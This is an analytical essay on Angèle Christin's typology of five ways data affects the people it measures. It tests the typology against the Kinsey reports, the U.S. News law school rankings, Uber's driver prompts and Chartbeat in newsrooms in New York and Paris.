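# Angèle Christin's "What Data Can Do": five mechanisms by which data affects the people it measures

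## The article and its five mechanisms

Angèle Christin's *What Data Can Do* (2020), published in the *International Journal of Communication*, is an article in the sociology of quantification, the study of how societies use numbers and are affected by them. It classifies the ways data affects the people and organisations it measures into five types: tracking, homogenizing, triaging, nudging and valuating. Christin has a doctorate in sociology from Princeton and teaches communication at Stanford, according to her Stanford University profile page, *Angele Christin*. Much of her earlier research followed journalists and criminal courts as they adopted new software, and the article draws on both.

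Christin asks what happens when someone introduces data into a setting, especially to the people and activities the data describes, which she calls the data's "subjects". When a magazine ranks law schools, the subjects are the schools, not the magazine's staff or the applicants who read the ranking. Christin leaves those other groups largely to future research.

Christin defines data as any numerical information that people can use for reference, analysis, calculation or computer operations. The technology doesn't matter, so a police card file from 1879 counts as much as a server log, and she calls the paper kind "analog data". Because only numbers qualify, a photograph or a written complaint isn't data until somebody codes it as numbers. Christin doesn't always keep to this definition. The 1879 card file, which the French police officer Alphonse Bertillon devised to identify repeat offenders,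 held mug shots alongside heights and foot sizes, and her table of data types includes algorithms, which are procedures rather than information.

Christin takes the term "mechanism" from Peter Hedström and analytical sociology, a school that explains social facts by tracing the steps that produce them. Hedström defines mechanisms as sets of entities and activities, linked so that they "regularly bring about a particular type of outcome". Christin counts technologies, routines and whole professional fields as entities, as well as individual people. Under this definition, anyone who names a mechanism must describe both a process and an outcome.

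### The five mechanisms

Tracking is the monitoring of people's behaviour and activities, usually person by person. It works through internalization. People know that they are being recorded and that the record could count against them, but not exactly what it contains or who will look at it. So they watch themselves and behave more normally to avoid standing out. Legal scholars of privacy describe the result as a "chilling effect" on public life, while scholars of surveillance describe it as power exercised from a distance. Christin thinks both accounts depend on internalization. She adds that it is never complete, because some people don't know they are being tracked and others learn to hide their activity.

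Homogenizing makes units more similar. It starts with commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of a single quantity. A haircut and a sack of flour have little in common until each has a price, and then a haircut might be worth three sacks of flour. According to the foreword *What Numbers Do*, numbers differ in degree and not in kind. Once a common scale exists, the units being measured may also begin to copy whatever scores well. Christin uses one word for both results, but one can happen without the other, as when two schools look alike in a ranking for years but remain quite different.

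Triaging takes its name from medicine, where staff sort patients by urgency. Someone measures people or things, and a rule sorts them into categories, each with a treatment fixed in advance. Organisations use triaging when resources are scarce or there are too many decisions for people to make one at a time, and they usually expect it to be more objective than human judgement. Christin's main concern is that it often reproduces inequality, because a rule fitted to records of discriminatory decisions will repeat the discrimination.

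Nudging means using data to get people to change their behaviour in a direction that someone values. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized "nudge" as a name for gentle steering that leaves people free to choose otherwise. Christin's category is much wider, including sales targets, bonuses and the stopwatch on the factory floor, and she concedes that "not-so-gentle shoving" would often be the better name. Nudging relies on reactivity, the tendency of people to change what they do because someone is measuring them. It overlaps with internalization, but people under tracking try to be inconspicuous, whereas people under nudging move toward a goal that someone has set, or pretend to. Christin stresses that nudges often fail because people drag their feet, game the numbers or object openly.

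Valuating is the mechanism by which data can raise the visibility, worth or legitimacy of whatever it measures. Building a measure that many organisations accept takes a great deal of negotiation, which gives the resulting number legitimacy even after people have forgotten the work. Numbers also have a reputation for being rational and scientific. As a result, people tend to give more weight to things that have been counted. "Worth" here means importance in a debate, not approval. For example, campaigners against corruption build indexes of it because measuring corruption makes it matter more.

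The last column of the table below lists the kinds of data that Christin's summary table pairs with each mechanism. Metadata is information about a communication, such as who called whom and when; biometrics are measurements of the body.

| Mechanism | Process | Outcome | Kinds of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | People know of the monitoring and police themselves (internalization) | Behaviour moves toward the normal | Metadata, big data, biometrics |
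| Homogenizing | A common scale replaces differences of kind (commensuration) | Units look alike and may become alike | Prices, rankings, ratings |
| Triaging | A rule sorts cases into categories with set treatments | Different treatment, often along old lines of inequality | Algorithms, artificial intelligence |
| Nudging | Someone exploits people's response to measurement (reactivity) | Behaviour moves toward a chosen goal | Indicators, metrics, measurements |
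| Valuating | Numbers lend credibility to what they count | The thing measured gains weight in decisions | Indexes, barometers, reports |

### Keeping the mechanisms apart

Christin says the list is not exhaustive and invites others to extend it. She adds that the mechanisms overlap in practice, so a single ranking or piece of software may set off several at once. She still wants to keep them separate in analysis because they involve different entities and produce different outcomes.

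She tests this on homogenizing and nudging, the two mechanisms most easily confused. Law schools that gamed the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings became more alike, so a reaction to measurement ended in homogenization. Christin doesn't call all of this nudging, because homogenizing can happen without any nudge. She writes that it is reasonable to assume the magazine had no plan to push law schools in a particular direction. It wanted to inform applicants and sell copies.

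This works if a nudge requires somebody with an aim, as her definition seems to. But it makes the whole difference depend on what the publisher intends. A dean trying to raise a school's ranking and a salesman trying to meet a target are doing much the same thing, and Christin takes the concept of reactivity from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied these same law schools. Intentions are also hard to establish from outside, and Christin assumes one here. She acknowledges that this needs more work, and notes that nudging and valuating are usually intended while tracking and homogenizing mostly are not.

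Christin also suggests in closing that tracking may be a step that most of the other mechanisms require, and valuating seems to follow whenever anyone turns something into data. If that is right, we learn very little about a particular case from a "yes" for either, which is a larger consequence than she draws. Her three worked cases support this, since the Kinsey reports, the newsroom software Chartbeat and the criminal risk tool COMPAS all get a yes for both. The typology distinguishes between them only by homogenizing, triaging and nudging.

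### Three arguments about the study of data

The article uses the typology to make three wider arguments, all aimed at critical data studies, the interdisciplinary field that examines the social power of data systems.

Christin starts from data, which is far older than the computer, and asks what digitization leaves unchanged, whereas scholars who write about platforms and algorithms naturally notice what is new about them. Her five mechanisms seem to apply equally well to paper and digital cases, so she suspects that the big data "revolution" may be an intensification of processes more than two centuries old. This is a useful corrective, but some of the continuity comes from how she built the list. She picked mechanisms that make sense of many cases and illustrated each with old and new examples, so a process peculiar to computers was unlikely to be included. Showing that a mechanism is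 old also doesn't establish whether it now works so much faster, or on so many more people, that the outcome is different.

Christin also thinks the field lacks work between broad theory and single case studies. Sweeping theories of what data does to society largely leave out the organisations where people use it, while findings from close studies of single sites reveal little about other places. She wants what the sociologist Robert Merton called middle-range theory, which covers a limited range of cases and applies across them.

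Finally, she proposes splitting "data" into narrower terms. Researchers already use different vocabularies depending on the mechanism they study. For example, those who study tracking write about metadata, while those who study homogenizing write about rankings. She takes this as a sign that the word "data" covers too much. Her evidence is her impression of the literature rather than a count of papers, but the pattern is plausible.

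Christin takes the concept of commensuration from a 1998 article by Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, who treated it as a social process with its own consequences rather than a neutral technique. Her account of why people trust numbers draws most on the historian Theodore Porter. As *The Challenge of Quantification* summarizes his view, the apparent impartiality of numbers gives authority to officials who otherwise have little. She also follows Merton in how general she makes the theory.

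### The Kinsey reports

The article begins and ends with Alfred Kinsey, the Indiana University zoologist whose team interviewed thousands of Americans about their sex lives and published the results as statistics. Christin relies here on the historian Sarah Igo, who devotes the last part of *The Averaged American* (2007) to the public's response.

Christin runs the two Kinsey reports together. The first, *Sexual Behavior in the Human Male*, came out in 1948; she gives its title as *Sexual Behavior in the American Male*. The second, *Sexual Behavior in the Human Female*, followed in 1953. Among the reactions she places after the 1948 volume is an angry letter from a man who refused to believe that 62% of adult women masturbate. He had seen the figure in a magazine, and it almost certainly came from the 1953 report. In another, the anthropologist Margaret Mead remarked that people were buying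 the report "just to look themselves up". Christin doesn't date the remark, but it seems to date from 1948, since Mead speaks of a time before there was any Kinsey report. A third reaction, a columnist's complaint that Americans had been "statisticized", could belong to either year.

The mix-up matters because the public received the two books very differently. The first sold over 200,000 copies in two months, and Americans agreed five to one in a Gallup poll that it was good to have the information, according to PBS's *Kinsey in the News*, a collection of press coverage. Of more than a thousand letters that reached Kinsey's team in the first month, only six were unfavourable, according to American Heritage's *1947 Fifty Years Ago*. The reaction in 1953 was harsher. A congressional committee looked into possible Communist connections, Kinsey soon lost his research funding, and a Kansas newspaper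 dropped its five-part series after one instalment. Christin's statement that many readers "vehemently criticized" the reports fits 1953 better than 1948.

Christin finds three mechanisms at work and two absent. She counts tracking as present because many people saw the project as an intrusion on privacy and because, as Mead observed, they internalized the numbers. *Dear Doctor Kinsey*, a historian's study of letters sent after the 1953 volume, gives further evidence that readers used the reports to examine themselves. It describes women searching their own queer desires. Yet this is not quite the process Christin defines, because someone who looks himself up in a table is not adjusting his behaviour for fear of a watcher. Hardly any of these readers had been interviewed (the second report covered 5,940 women), and Kinsey held no records on the rest. Christin can call them data subjects only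 by following Kinsey, who meant his figures to describe the whole American population. Igo describes their position better when she says that the public of a modern survey is at once its object, its participant and its audience. Most of what Christin calls internalization here happened to the audience, and it was often pleasant. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Igo's History Scores Above Average, Though*, Igo reports that many Americans found the figures reassuring because they could find their own place on the spectrum.

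Christin cites the reports as an example of homogenizing because they made all sexual acts commensurable, including homosexual ones. Critics at the time objected to this. At a conference on the male volume in March 1948, Mead accused Kinsey of treating sex "as an impersonal, meaningless act", and the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr complained that he analysed sexual drives as if they were merely biological. But *National Inquirers*, a review of Igo's book in The Wilson Quarterly, argues that the interviews were meant to chart differences in belief and practice, and Kinsey did break his figures down by age, class and religion. Both points can be true, since people need a common scale to see how far apart they are. This evidence supports commensuration, but it doesn't show that Americans' sex lives, or even their ideas of them, became more alike.

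The case for valuating is the strongest. Christin credits the reports with making sex a subject of public discussion and normalizing a wide range of practices. According to *What Numbers Do*, measures of sexual behaviour also shaped the American gay rights movement, and 10% became the accepted estimate of the gay population. The effect was uneven, however. Nursing Clio's *Dropping the K Bomb* (2013) describes how various medical professionals used the 1953 volume to support their existing idea of the healthy woman, who enjoyed sex, but only within marriage and only in the approved way. That definition excluded much of what Kinsey had found to be common.

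Christin finds no triaging in Kinsey's case, because falling into one of his groups had no immediate, predefined consequences for anyone. In April 1948, *Time* reported that the US Public Health Service would aim its campaigns against venereal disease at the groups Kinsey believed to be most sexually active. That plan did sort people and treat the groups differently, but officials chose it later for whole groups, and no rule tied it to an individual's score, so Christin's conclusion holds.

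Christin's conclusion that Kinsey's project did not nudge people is less secure. Her reason is that Kinsey presented it as objective description, not moralizing. Igo notes that social surveyors of the period generally claimed to describe society without prescribing to it, but such a disclaimer is weak evidence about intentions. Time's *Statistician of Sex* points out that Kinsey called anything "biologically normal" if enough people or animals did it, and Niebuhr had already attacked the assumption that "new norms can be created by a statistical study". The marriage counsellor Emily Mudd wrote in *Collier's* in 1953 that her profession had used the first report as a yardstick for the average and would use the second to educate couples. On Christin's definition, a counsellor who shows a wife the figures so that she will judge her husband less harshly is nudging. Christin's conclusion therefore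 holds for Kinsey's stated purpose, but not for everything that others did with his data.

### Reception

Searches of the web, arXiv and PubMed turned up no study that applies Christin's typology to a new case or argues against it, although a full citation index might list some. The nearest parallel is a typology of health data by Fiske, Degelsegger-Márquez and colleagues (2022), in *Value-creation in the health data domain*, based on interviews with fifteen physicians in northern Germany and six experts in clinical-trial data. Like Christin, they warn that their categories overlap and are incomplete. But they classify what health data helps its users do, whereas Christin classifies how data affects the people it measures.

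## Law school rankings, Uber drivers and other cases from earlier research

Christin illustrates her mechanisms mostly with other people's research. The best documented case is the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking of American law schools, which Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied for years. For *Fear of Falling* (2007), they conducted 140 in-depth interviews with law school administrators, faculty and staff. They also visited seven schools, spoke briefly with 93 prospective students, analysed admissions statistics and interviewed 30 business school administrators for comparison. Their 2016 book, *Engines of Anxiety*, draws on more than 200 in-depth interviews.

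### One scale for every law school

The *U.S. News* law school ranking started in 1987 as an opinion poll. The magazine surveyed 183 law school deans, got 96 replies, and published a top 20 based on how often each school appeared in the deans' top tens. In 1990 it began ranking law schools every year with a formula, and from 1992 it ranked every school accredited by the American Bar Association. In other professional fields it listed only the top 25 or 50, so a weak or unusual law school couldn't stay off the list the way a similar business school could.

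The formula combined reputation, selectivity, job placement and faculty resources into one score. It gave schools no credit for serving poor or minority students, Christin's main example of a difference that the ranking erased. Deidré Keller, dean of law at the historically Black Florida A&M University, said that to make selectivity a hallmark of quality "we would have to be acting against our mission", according to TaxProf Blog's *New York Times, Defending Its Rankings, U.S. News Takes Aim*.

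So the schools came to look alike on paper, and interviews offer some evidence that they also became more alike in fact. Administrators told Sauder and Espeland that they were spending more on marketing, to impress the people who fill in the reputation survey, and more on merit scholarships, to improve the statistics of the incoming class. If many schools do both, they become more alike. But the interviews are better evidence that deans felt a common pressure than of how much the schools changed. Measuring that change would require comparing budgets and student intakes before and after 1990.

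Law schools copied one another's methods of reporting graduate employment. They typically used to count graduates as employed only if they worked in law. As Espeland and Sauder explained in Good Authority's *Law school administrators would like al-Qaeda to go after U.S. News* (2016), some schools noticed that nobody had defined "employed" and began to count taxi drivers and fast-food workers, which raised their employment figures sharply. Rival schools then fell in the ranking and adopted the same practice, even where they thought it made the figure less useful. Soon many were reporting employment of nearly 100% in bad job markets, although their graduates were no better employed than before. Other schools hired their own graduates, admitted more students to part-time programmes to protect their average test scores, or timed professors' leave to improve the student-faculty ratio.

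Business schools are a useful comparison because several publications rank them. Their administrators also described gaming the rankings and shifting money around, but small changes in rank hurt them less and they kept more control over their reputations. This fits Christin's account of homogenizing well, since the pressure to converge seems to depend on everyone using the same scale and to weaken when there are several.

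Christin calls the law school case homogenizing without nudging because *U.S. News* apparently had no plan for how schools should behave. That may be true of 1990, but Espeland and Sauder told Good Authority that the magazine has since adjusted its formula, in some cases to discourage particular kinds of gaming. A publisher that does this has at least a narrow aim for how schools behave.

### The boycott of 2022

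In November 2022 Yale Law School stopped supplying data to *U.S. News*. Its dean, Heather Gerken, called the rankings "profoundly flawed" and said they discouraged support for public-interest careers, need-based aid and working-class students, according to Lat's *The New U.S. News Rankings*. More than 60 schools followed. This was risky because schools that refused to cooperate in the ranking's early years had dropped sharply. Espeland and Sauder told Good Authority that leaving would be much riskier for schools outside the elite, which rely on the ranking to prove their standing to applicants.

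*U.S. News* responded by ranking schools from data that the American Bar Association already requires them to publish, so it no longer needs their cooperation. Schools that still answer its survey get a more detailed profile, according to 2Civility. It also reduced the weight of opinion surveys of academics, lawyers and judges, which had made up 40% of the score, as Higher Ed Dive reported. The weight of scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test, fell from 11.25% to 5%, and the weight of undergraduate grades fell from 8.75% to 4%, according to The Harvard Crimson. Jobs and bar passage now make up 58%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026). Schools also get more credit for graduates on fellowships that the school pays for, which partly addresses the complaint about public-interest work.

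The boycott therefore changed how *U.S. News* ranks law schools, but the schools that joined it were still ranked. Penn's law school tied for fourth place in the 2026 ranking, in its fourth year of refusing to send data, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026). *U.S. News* asked 200 schools for data, and 157 replied. The 43 that didn't are fewer than joined the boycott, so some schools have presumably started sending data again. Commensuration evidently doesn't need the consent of the people it measures, as long as the records are public and an audience wants the ranking.

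The same ranking put Stanford alone in first place and Yale in a tie for second with Chicago. Yale had held first place, sometimes jointly, since 1990. Employment was part of the reason for the change. Of Stanford's 2024 graduates, 98.4% had full-time, long-term jobs or were in further study, compared with 96.2% of Yale's, a gap of about five people in Yale's class of 215. The law professor Derek Muller told Bloomberg Government that small changes matter when schools are this close, though he still thinks the ranking gives applicants a fair idea of the broad tiers.

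Academics haven't fully adopted the magazine's order. They place Berkeley joint fifth in their survey, but it ranks 16th overall (TaxProf Blog, 2026). Some older ideas of quality have survived more than three decades of a common scale, at least among the people who run law schools.

### Uber and the meaning of a nudge

Christin's discussion of digital nudging relies on *Uberland* (2018), by the ethnographer Alex Rosenblat. Uber sends its drivers predictions of surge pricing (higher fares where demand is high), phone notifications, and weekly performance reports to get them to work longer hours and keep passengers happy. One message read "Make more money, don't stop now!"

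Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) defines a nudge more strictly, as a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be easy to avoid. The message about making more money fits this definition, but a surge fare doesn't, because it changes what the driver earns. The prediction of a surge is harder to classify, since it doesn't change any fare but would have no effect if surge fares didn't exist. A weekly report is a nudge if nothing depends on it. But drivers with low ratings or low acceptance rates can lose access to the app, so a report on those figures is also partly a warning.

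Other features of the app are even less gentle. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) describes "forward dispatch", which assigns a driver the next ride before the current one ends. Formally, this is a default with an opt-out, of the kind Thaler and Sunstein made famous. Drivers could pause it, but it restarted whenever they logged back in and accepted another ride. Uber also hid the passenger's destination until the driver had accepted, which made it hard to judge whether a trip would pay.

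Christin's wider definition is useful here because a driver gets the message, the surge and the report from the same company, on the same phone and for the same purpose. It would be odd to study only the part that involves no money. The definition also connects Uber to the factory, where engineers combined the stopwatch with piece rates long before anyone spoke of nudges. But it doesn't distinguish between persuading people, paying them and threatening them, which matters if we want to know whether drivers are free to refuse, or why they comply. It also replaces Thaler and Sunstein's requirement that a nudge should leave people better off in their own judgment with the weaker requirement that the people in charge prefer the result.

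Surge pricing is also a doubtful example of nudging, because Christin bases nudging on how people react to being measured. A surge measures riders' demand, and a driver who heads toward it is reacting to a price. The ratings and the weekly report fit her mechanism much better.

The research that Kellogg and colleagues review describes drivers who found surges erratic and unreliable, and workers who felt powerless against automatic dispatch. These accounts show a lot about resentment, but not whether the prompts work, since they can't separate the hours a driver works because of a message from the hours the driver would have worked anyway.

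### Six mechanisms of control at work

In *Algorithms at Work*, published the same year as Christin's typology, Kellogg and colleagues review more than 1,100 articles, according to Social Europe's *Algorithmic control* (2021). They build on Richard Edwards's *Contested Terrain* (1979), a book about how employers control workers and how workers resist. Edwards divided control into direction, evaluation and discipline, and Kellogg and colleagues find two algorithmic mechanisms for each. The last column below roughly matches these mechanisms with Christin's five, a comparison neither work makes.

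| Part of control | Mechanism | Example | Nearest of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Restricting | Food-delivery apps show couriers only some of the available shifts | None |
| Direction | Recommending | Uber advises erratic drivers to rest | Nudging |
| Evaluation | Recording | Trucking firms log speed, idling and braking | Tracking |
| Evaluation | Rating | A company gives each contractor a single score | Homogenizing |
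| Discipline | Replacing | Platforms remove workers whose ratings fall too low | Triaging |
| Discipline | Rewarding | Software gives instant, game-like rewards | Nudging |

Restricting doesn't fit any of the five mechanisms well. People can resist a nudge or pretend to comply with it, but a courier can't choose a shift that the app never displays. Restricting seems a strong candidate for a sixth mechanism.

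Some of the matches also depend on whose point of view we take. Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, used software to decide which messages to answer first. The word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency aid. By moving such messages up the queue, the charity cut the response time for high-risk texters from 120 seconds to 39. Kellogg and colleagues classify this as recommending because they focus on the volunteers. For the texters, it is clearly triaging, and it probably helped them.

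The table has no row for valuating because employers rarely set out to raise a worker's standing, although ratings can have that effect. One freelancer on the platform Upwork called them "our billboard". Campaigners, by contrast, often measure an issue in order to raise its standing. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, publishes the Global Corruption Barometer and has published a Bribe Payers Index, and Christin says that such measures helped to structure the field of anti-corruption policy. The example is plausible, but it is unclear whether the data's subject is corruption, which gains weight as an issue, or a government with a bad score, which loses standing.

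### Is algorithmic control new?

The two works seem to disagree about how much is new. In the typology, Christin suspects that digital data mostly intensifies old processes. *Algorithms at Work*, which she co-wrote, argues that algorithmic control is distinct from the two forms of control employers relied on over the past century. Those were technical control, in which machinery sets the pace, as on an assembly line, and bureaucratic control, which works through rules, job descriptions and promotions. The paper argues that algorithms can be faster, more interactive and more opaque than either, and also more comprehensive, because sensors pick up even movement and speech.

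The two works conflict less than they seem to, because they compare different things. Christin's typology classifies kinds of effect, and a bad appraisal in a personnel file can have the same kind of effect as a bad rating on a phone. Kellogg and colleagues review how employers produce such effects, and for nearly every mechanism they first describe what carries over from earlier forms of control.

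"Triaging" accurately describes both bureaucratic evaluations and platform deactivations, but it leaves out most of what a driver would complain about. Under bureaucratic control, a worker might be evaluated months after the event by a supervisor who was there. A platform can cut a driver off as soon as a rating drops, sometimes because of an error, and the driver may never reach a human manager.

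The later review *Algorithmic Management* cautions against assuming that these systems are novel, because researchers have paid too little attention to history to know what is new about them, and most still need human managers to act on their output. It also cites research on wearable devices in labour-intensive workplaces. The devices brought standardized tasks and staff cuts where workers had little bargaining power, but the same standardization made the work less intense where they had a lot. This is awkward for any theory of mechanisms, including Christin's, because a mechanism is supposed to produce a particular type of outcome regularly. Her typology needs at least to account for the power of the people being measured.

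### From police cards to licence plate readers

Christin classes both Bertillon's card file of 1879 and today's automatic licence plate readers as tracking, and both help police identify people. But Bertillon measured suspects in custody, while a plate reader records whoever drives past. For *Big Data Surveillance*, Brayne (2017) studied the Los Angeles Police Department for two and a half years. She found that some practices amplified older ones, but she considers others fundamental transformations. Police databases now include people who have never had direct contact with the police, and automatic alerts let officers watch far more people than before.

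This also affects internalization. A man whom Bertillon's staff had measured knew about it, but many drivers don't know that a camera has recorded their plate, so they can't adjust to it. The card file was also meant mainly to expose repeat offenders, not to make people behave, and it could expose them whether or not anyone internalized anything.

Christin cites an essay by the legal scholar Daniel Solove for the "chilling effect", in which people censor themselves because they know they are being tracked. The essay argues for the effect but doesn't measure it. Research on workplaces provides more direct evidence. Kellogg and colleagues cite studies in which constant surveillance led workers to police their own conduct, and report that workers may also match their peers when they can see one another's figures. But some of this may be because workers fear being fired, and it is weak evidence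 of how people behave when a website or a police camera tracks them.

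## Chartbeat in American and French newsrooms

Christin applies all five mechanisms to Chartbeat, a program that shows newsrooms how people are using their websites in real time. The company launched in 2009. The dashboard shows the number of people on the site, the average time they spend on each article, the likes, shares and tweets each article gets, and a ranking of the most popular articles. By August 2014, more than 3,000 sites in 35 countries were using Chartbeat, according to Christin's *When it comes to chasing clicks, journalists say one thing* (2014).

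Journalists usually talk about "clicks", as does Christin, but Chartbeat deliberately left pageviews off its dashboard. Christin and Petre (2020) explain in *Making Peace with Metrics* that the company promoted measures of "engagement", such as reading time, as more compatible with good journalism. Newsrooms also had other tools, including Google Analytics, so much of the research on clicks concerns web traffic figures in general, not just Chartbeat's.

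### Why the journalists are the data subjects

Chartbeat collects data about readers, but Christin treats journalists as its subjects because newsrooms use it to manage the popularity of articles and their writers, not to monitor readers. She calls this "refractive surveillance", a term Levy and Barocas coined in *Refractive Surveillance* (2018) for collecting information about one group in a way that helps someone control another group.

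Levy and Barocas's own case is retail stores, where sensors count customers, software forecasts demand in 15-minute blocks, and managers fit the staff's hours to the forecast. Because of this data about shoppers, a sales assistant may have to work two short shifts on the same day, with an unpaid gap between them. Levy and Barocas describe what vendors were selling at the time, but they didn't measure how many shops had bought it.

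The term "data subjects" suits newsrooms, but journalists only partly fit Christin's definition of it as the people being measured. Chartbeat measures readers directly and journalists only through them. Journalists also look at the dashboard themselves, so they are users of the data as well as its subjects. Treating them as data subjects is still reasonable, since an editor can reward or punish a writer over a number but can do very little to a reader. However, this choice leaves readers out of the analysis, even though the software records their every visit.

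Christin gives Chartbeat a yes for every mechanism except triaging:

- **Tracking:** The software monitors how popular each journalist's stories are, and journalists often internalize the pressure.
- **Homogenizing:** Print journalists assumed that articles of different types, lengths and sections couldn't be compared. Web analytics put them all on one scale, and writers began to copy what did well, which produced clickbait.
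- **Nudging:** Most newsrooms encourage journalists, openly or not, to rewrite headlines and pick topics that will raise traffic.
- **Valuating:** Popularity becomes a more prominent and legitimate basis for editorial decisions.
- **Triaging:** No treatment follows automatically from a number. Editors consider the data when they choose topics or place stories, but they consider other things too.

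The case for valuating is easy to accept. Darnton, a historian who wrote for *The New York Times* in the 1960s, recalled that "we really wrote for one another", and print journalists often left readers' letters unopened. But valuating raises the standing of popularity as a criterion, so a writer whose stories few people read may lose standing.

Tracking fits less well, because a journalist who checks the list of most-read articles hopes to stand out rather than avoid notice. That seems closer to nudging.

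### Fieldwork in New York and Paris

For her newsroom research between 2011 and 2015, Christin interviewed 101 journalists, editors, community managers and data specialists, and spent more than 500 hours observing eight newsrooms in New York and Paris. She shadowed people through their working day and followed their exchanges on Twitter. She also analysed emails and archives, and used statistics to study which kinds of article succeed online, according to LSE (2015).

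Observation mattered because journalists didn't always do what they said. Many writers told Christin that they didn't care about page views, yet almost all of them checked whether they were in the top ten. Editors described themselves as "Chartbeat addicts" and used live traffic to rewrite headlines and move stories around the homepage. Some writers resisted, for example by writing a clickbait piece every five articles to "reset the scale".

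Christin mainly compares two news sites, The Notebook in New York and LaPlace in Paris (both pseudonyms). She makes this comparison in an article, *Counting Clicks* (2018), and a book, *Metrics at Work* (2020). Both newsrooms used Chartbeat and had similar editorial goals and even similar office furniture.

| | The Notebook, New York | LaPlace, Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Editors | Relied heavily on traffic and often set goals for it | Watched traffic but worried that chasing it would damage the site's identity |
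| Staff writers | Treated traffic as a commercial matter outside their job | Followed their own figures closely, as a sign of influence on public debate |
| Organisation | Central authority, clear rules, separate roles | Loose hierarchy and vague rules, so writers had to judge themselves |

Some writers at LaPlace said their numbers affected their mood at work, The Society Pages reports. Christin had expected French journalists to care less about clicks than Americans do, because state subsidies to the French press leave them under less commercial pressure, according to Stanford News' *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you* (2018).

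Christin attributes the difference to the profession's history in each country. American journalists professionalized early and built a "wall" between the newsroom and the business office, which lets reporters leave traffic to the managers. French journalists have long seen themselves as intellectuals who take part in political debate, and they see a large audience as partly a commercial matter and partly a sign that the public is listening. In *What Does A ‘Click’ Count For?*, a review of the book, Zilberstein gives the example of 10,000 clicks, which a New York journalist may regard as a market success unrelated to the merit of the writing, and a Parisian as proof of having educated the public.

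The explanation is persuasive, but the main comparison covers only one newsroom in each country. The Notebook also had clearer roles than LaPlace, and clear roles might protect writers from traffic figures in any country. Christin herself lists a site's country, age, size, finances and management style among the reasons journalists react differently.

### Gawker, The New York Times and two staff revolts

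Caitlin Petre, a media scholar, provides a useful check because she compared newsrooms within one country. For *The Traffic Factories* (2015), she observed Chartbeat's offices for about five months. She conducted 22 interviews there, 30 at Gawker Media (a network of popular blogs), and 23 at *The New York Times*, where she could not observe the newsroom. Chartbeat could review the quotations she used, and it removed two of the 29 and trimmed three.

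Gawker and the *Times* both used Chartbeat, but very differently. Gawker displayed its top stories on a constantly updated screen called the Big Board, ranked its writers publicly by traffic, and paid bonuses based on its sites' visitor numbers. At the *Times*, editors mostly used the figures, if at all, to confirm decisions they had already made, and the paper limited reporters' access to them. This difference is at least as large as the one between The Notebook and LaPlace, and nationality can't explain it because both publications are American.

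Petre also found that Gawker's writers were stressed by traffic pressure, but many were more upset by abuse from readers, and some turned to their traffic figures for reassurance that they were good at their jobs. They generally didn't feel that being evaluated by traffic reduced their editorial freedom. Chartbeat understood that its numbers affected people emotionally. "It's the feeling that the number produces", one employee told Petre. The company designed the dashboard to make low traffic less discouraging and to give newsrooms something to celebrate.

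Nudging worked badly when managers were too blunt. LaPlace's founders had sold the site to a larger media group in 2011. In December 2012, under pressure from the new owner, the site's top editors sent the staff an email entitled "the battle for the audience". A second email announced individual meetings about goals and monthly reports on each writer's output. In a joint reply, the staff refused to follow quantitative goals and called the editors' obsession with metrics demoralizing. Yet these same French writers followed their own clicks closely, evidently valuing them as a sign of public influence while rejecting them as a target.

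Christin and Petre call this "overspelling", or making the link between metrics and money too explicit. Their other example is Deadspin, a sports site formerly owned by Gawker Media. In 2019 a private equity firm bought its parent company, and the new chief executive told editors he expected pageviews to quadruple. The firm also told Deadspin to stick to traditional sports stories. When the firm fired an editor who resisted, the entire editorial staff quit, and traffic collapsed.

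The Deadspin case is clearer than the LaPlace case. Most of LaPlace's staff left after the conflict, but the site still had fifteen full-time journalists in 2014 and didn't shrink to four until 2018. The owner's other decisions over those years may have mattered as much as the email.

### Did Chartbeat make newsrooms more alike?

According to the Stanford summary of *Metrics at Work*, analytics are not the "globally homogenizing forces" they are popularly believed to be. Yet in "What Data Can Do", published the same year, Christin writes that Chartbeat "clearly" has homogenizing effects. She seems to hold both views, which are compatible if they are about different things. Within a newsroom, traffic figures let an editor compare a war report with a recipe. Newsrooms in New York and Paris can both make this comparison and still operate quite differently.

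This reconciles the two works on commensuration. But homogenizing is also supposed to make the units more alike, or at least make them look alike. Christin cites clickbait as evidence that articles did become more alike, and writers plausibly copy successful headlines. However, interviews and observation can't show how widespread the copying was, and Petre called for systematic analysis of news content to find out. In the review *Angèle Christin* (2020), Møller Hartley similarly finds that the book leaves readers wondering how the two countries' different views of metrics affect the journalism they produce.

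Some evidence points the other way. The Notebook separated writers of slow, long-form pieces from bloggers who wrote quickly for clicks, and gave the former more prestige. Stiglich, in *Book Review*, notes that journalists in less "serious" sections or on insecure contracts had to keep using metrics to prove their worth, while those with secure jobs and prestigious beats could dismiss the numbers as commercial. A common scale may therefore have widened the differences between journalists in the same office. Deadspin's editors covered politics and culture partly because those stories attracted readers. The traffic data supported this variety, and the pressure for uniformity came from owners who believed a narrower site would grow faster.

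Christin and Petre conclude that a click on one article can mean something entirely different from a click on another. If so, the common scale didn't fully replace the older distinctions between articles. A homepage editor at a New York web magazine told the researchers that some very popular features, such as its advice column, "won't do" for the top of the page, while a managing editor there was delighted with the traffic for a 10,000-word essay.

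The contrast with law schools may explain why newsrooms haven't converged more. *U.S. News* publishes its ranking, so applicants can see when a school falls. Most of Chartbeat's clients require the company to keep their data confidential, so outsiders can't use it to rank newsrooms. The pressure to compare is therefore strongest inside each newsroom, where managers decide what the comparison means. Christin's yes fairly describes how Chartbeat represents articles, but it still needs evidence as a claim about journalists, whom she names as the subjects.

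### Who decides where a story goes?

Christin's conclusion that triaging did not occur fits what she saw. Editors checked live traffic and then moved stories by hand, and the homepage editor kept the advice column out of the top slot even though its traffic would have put it there.

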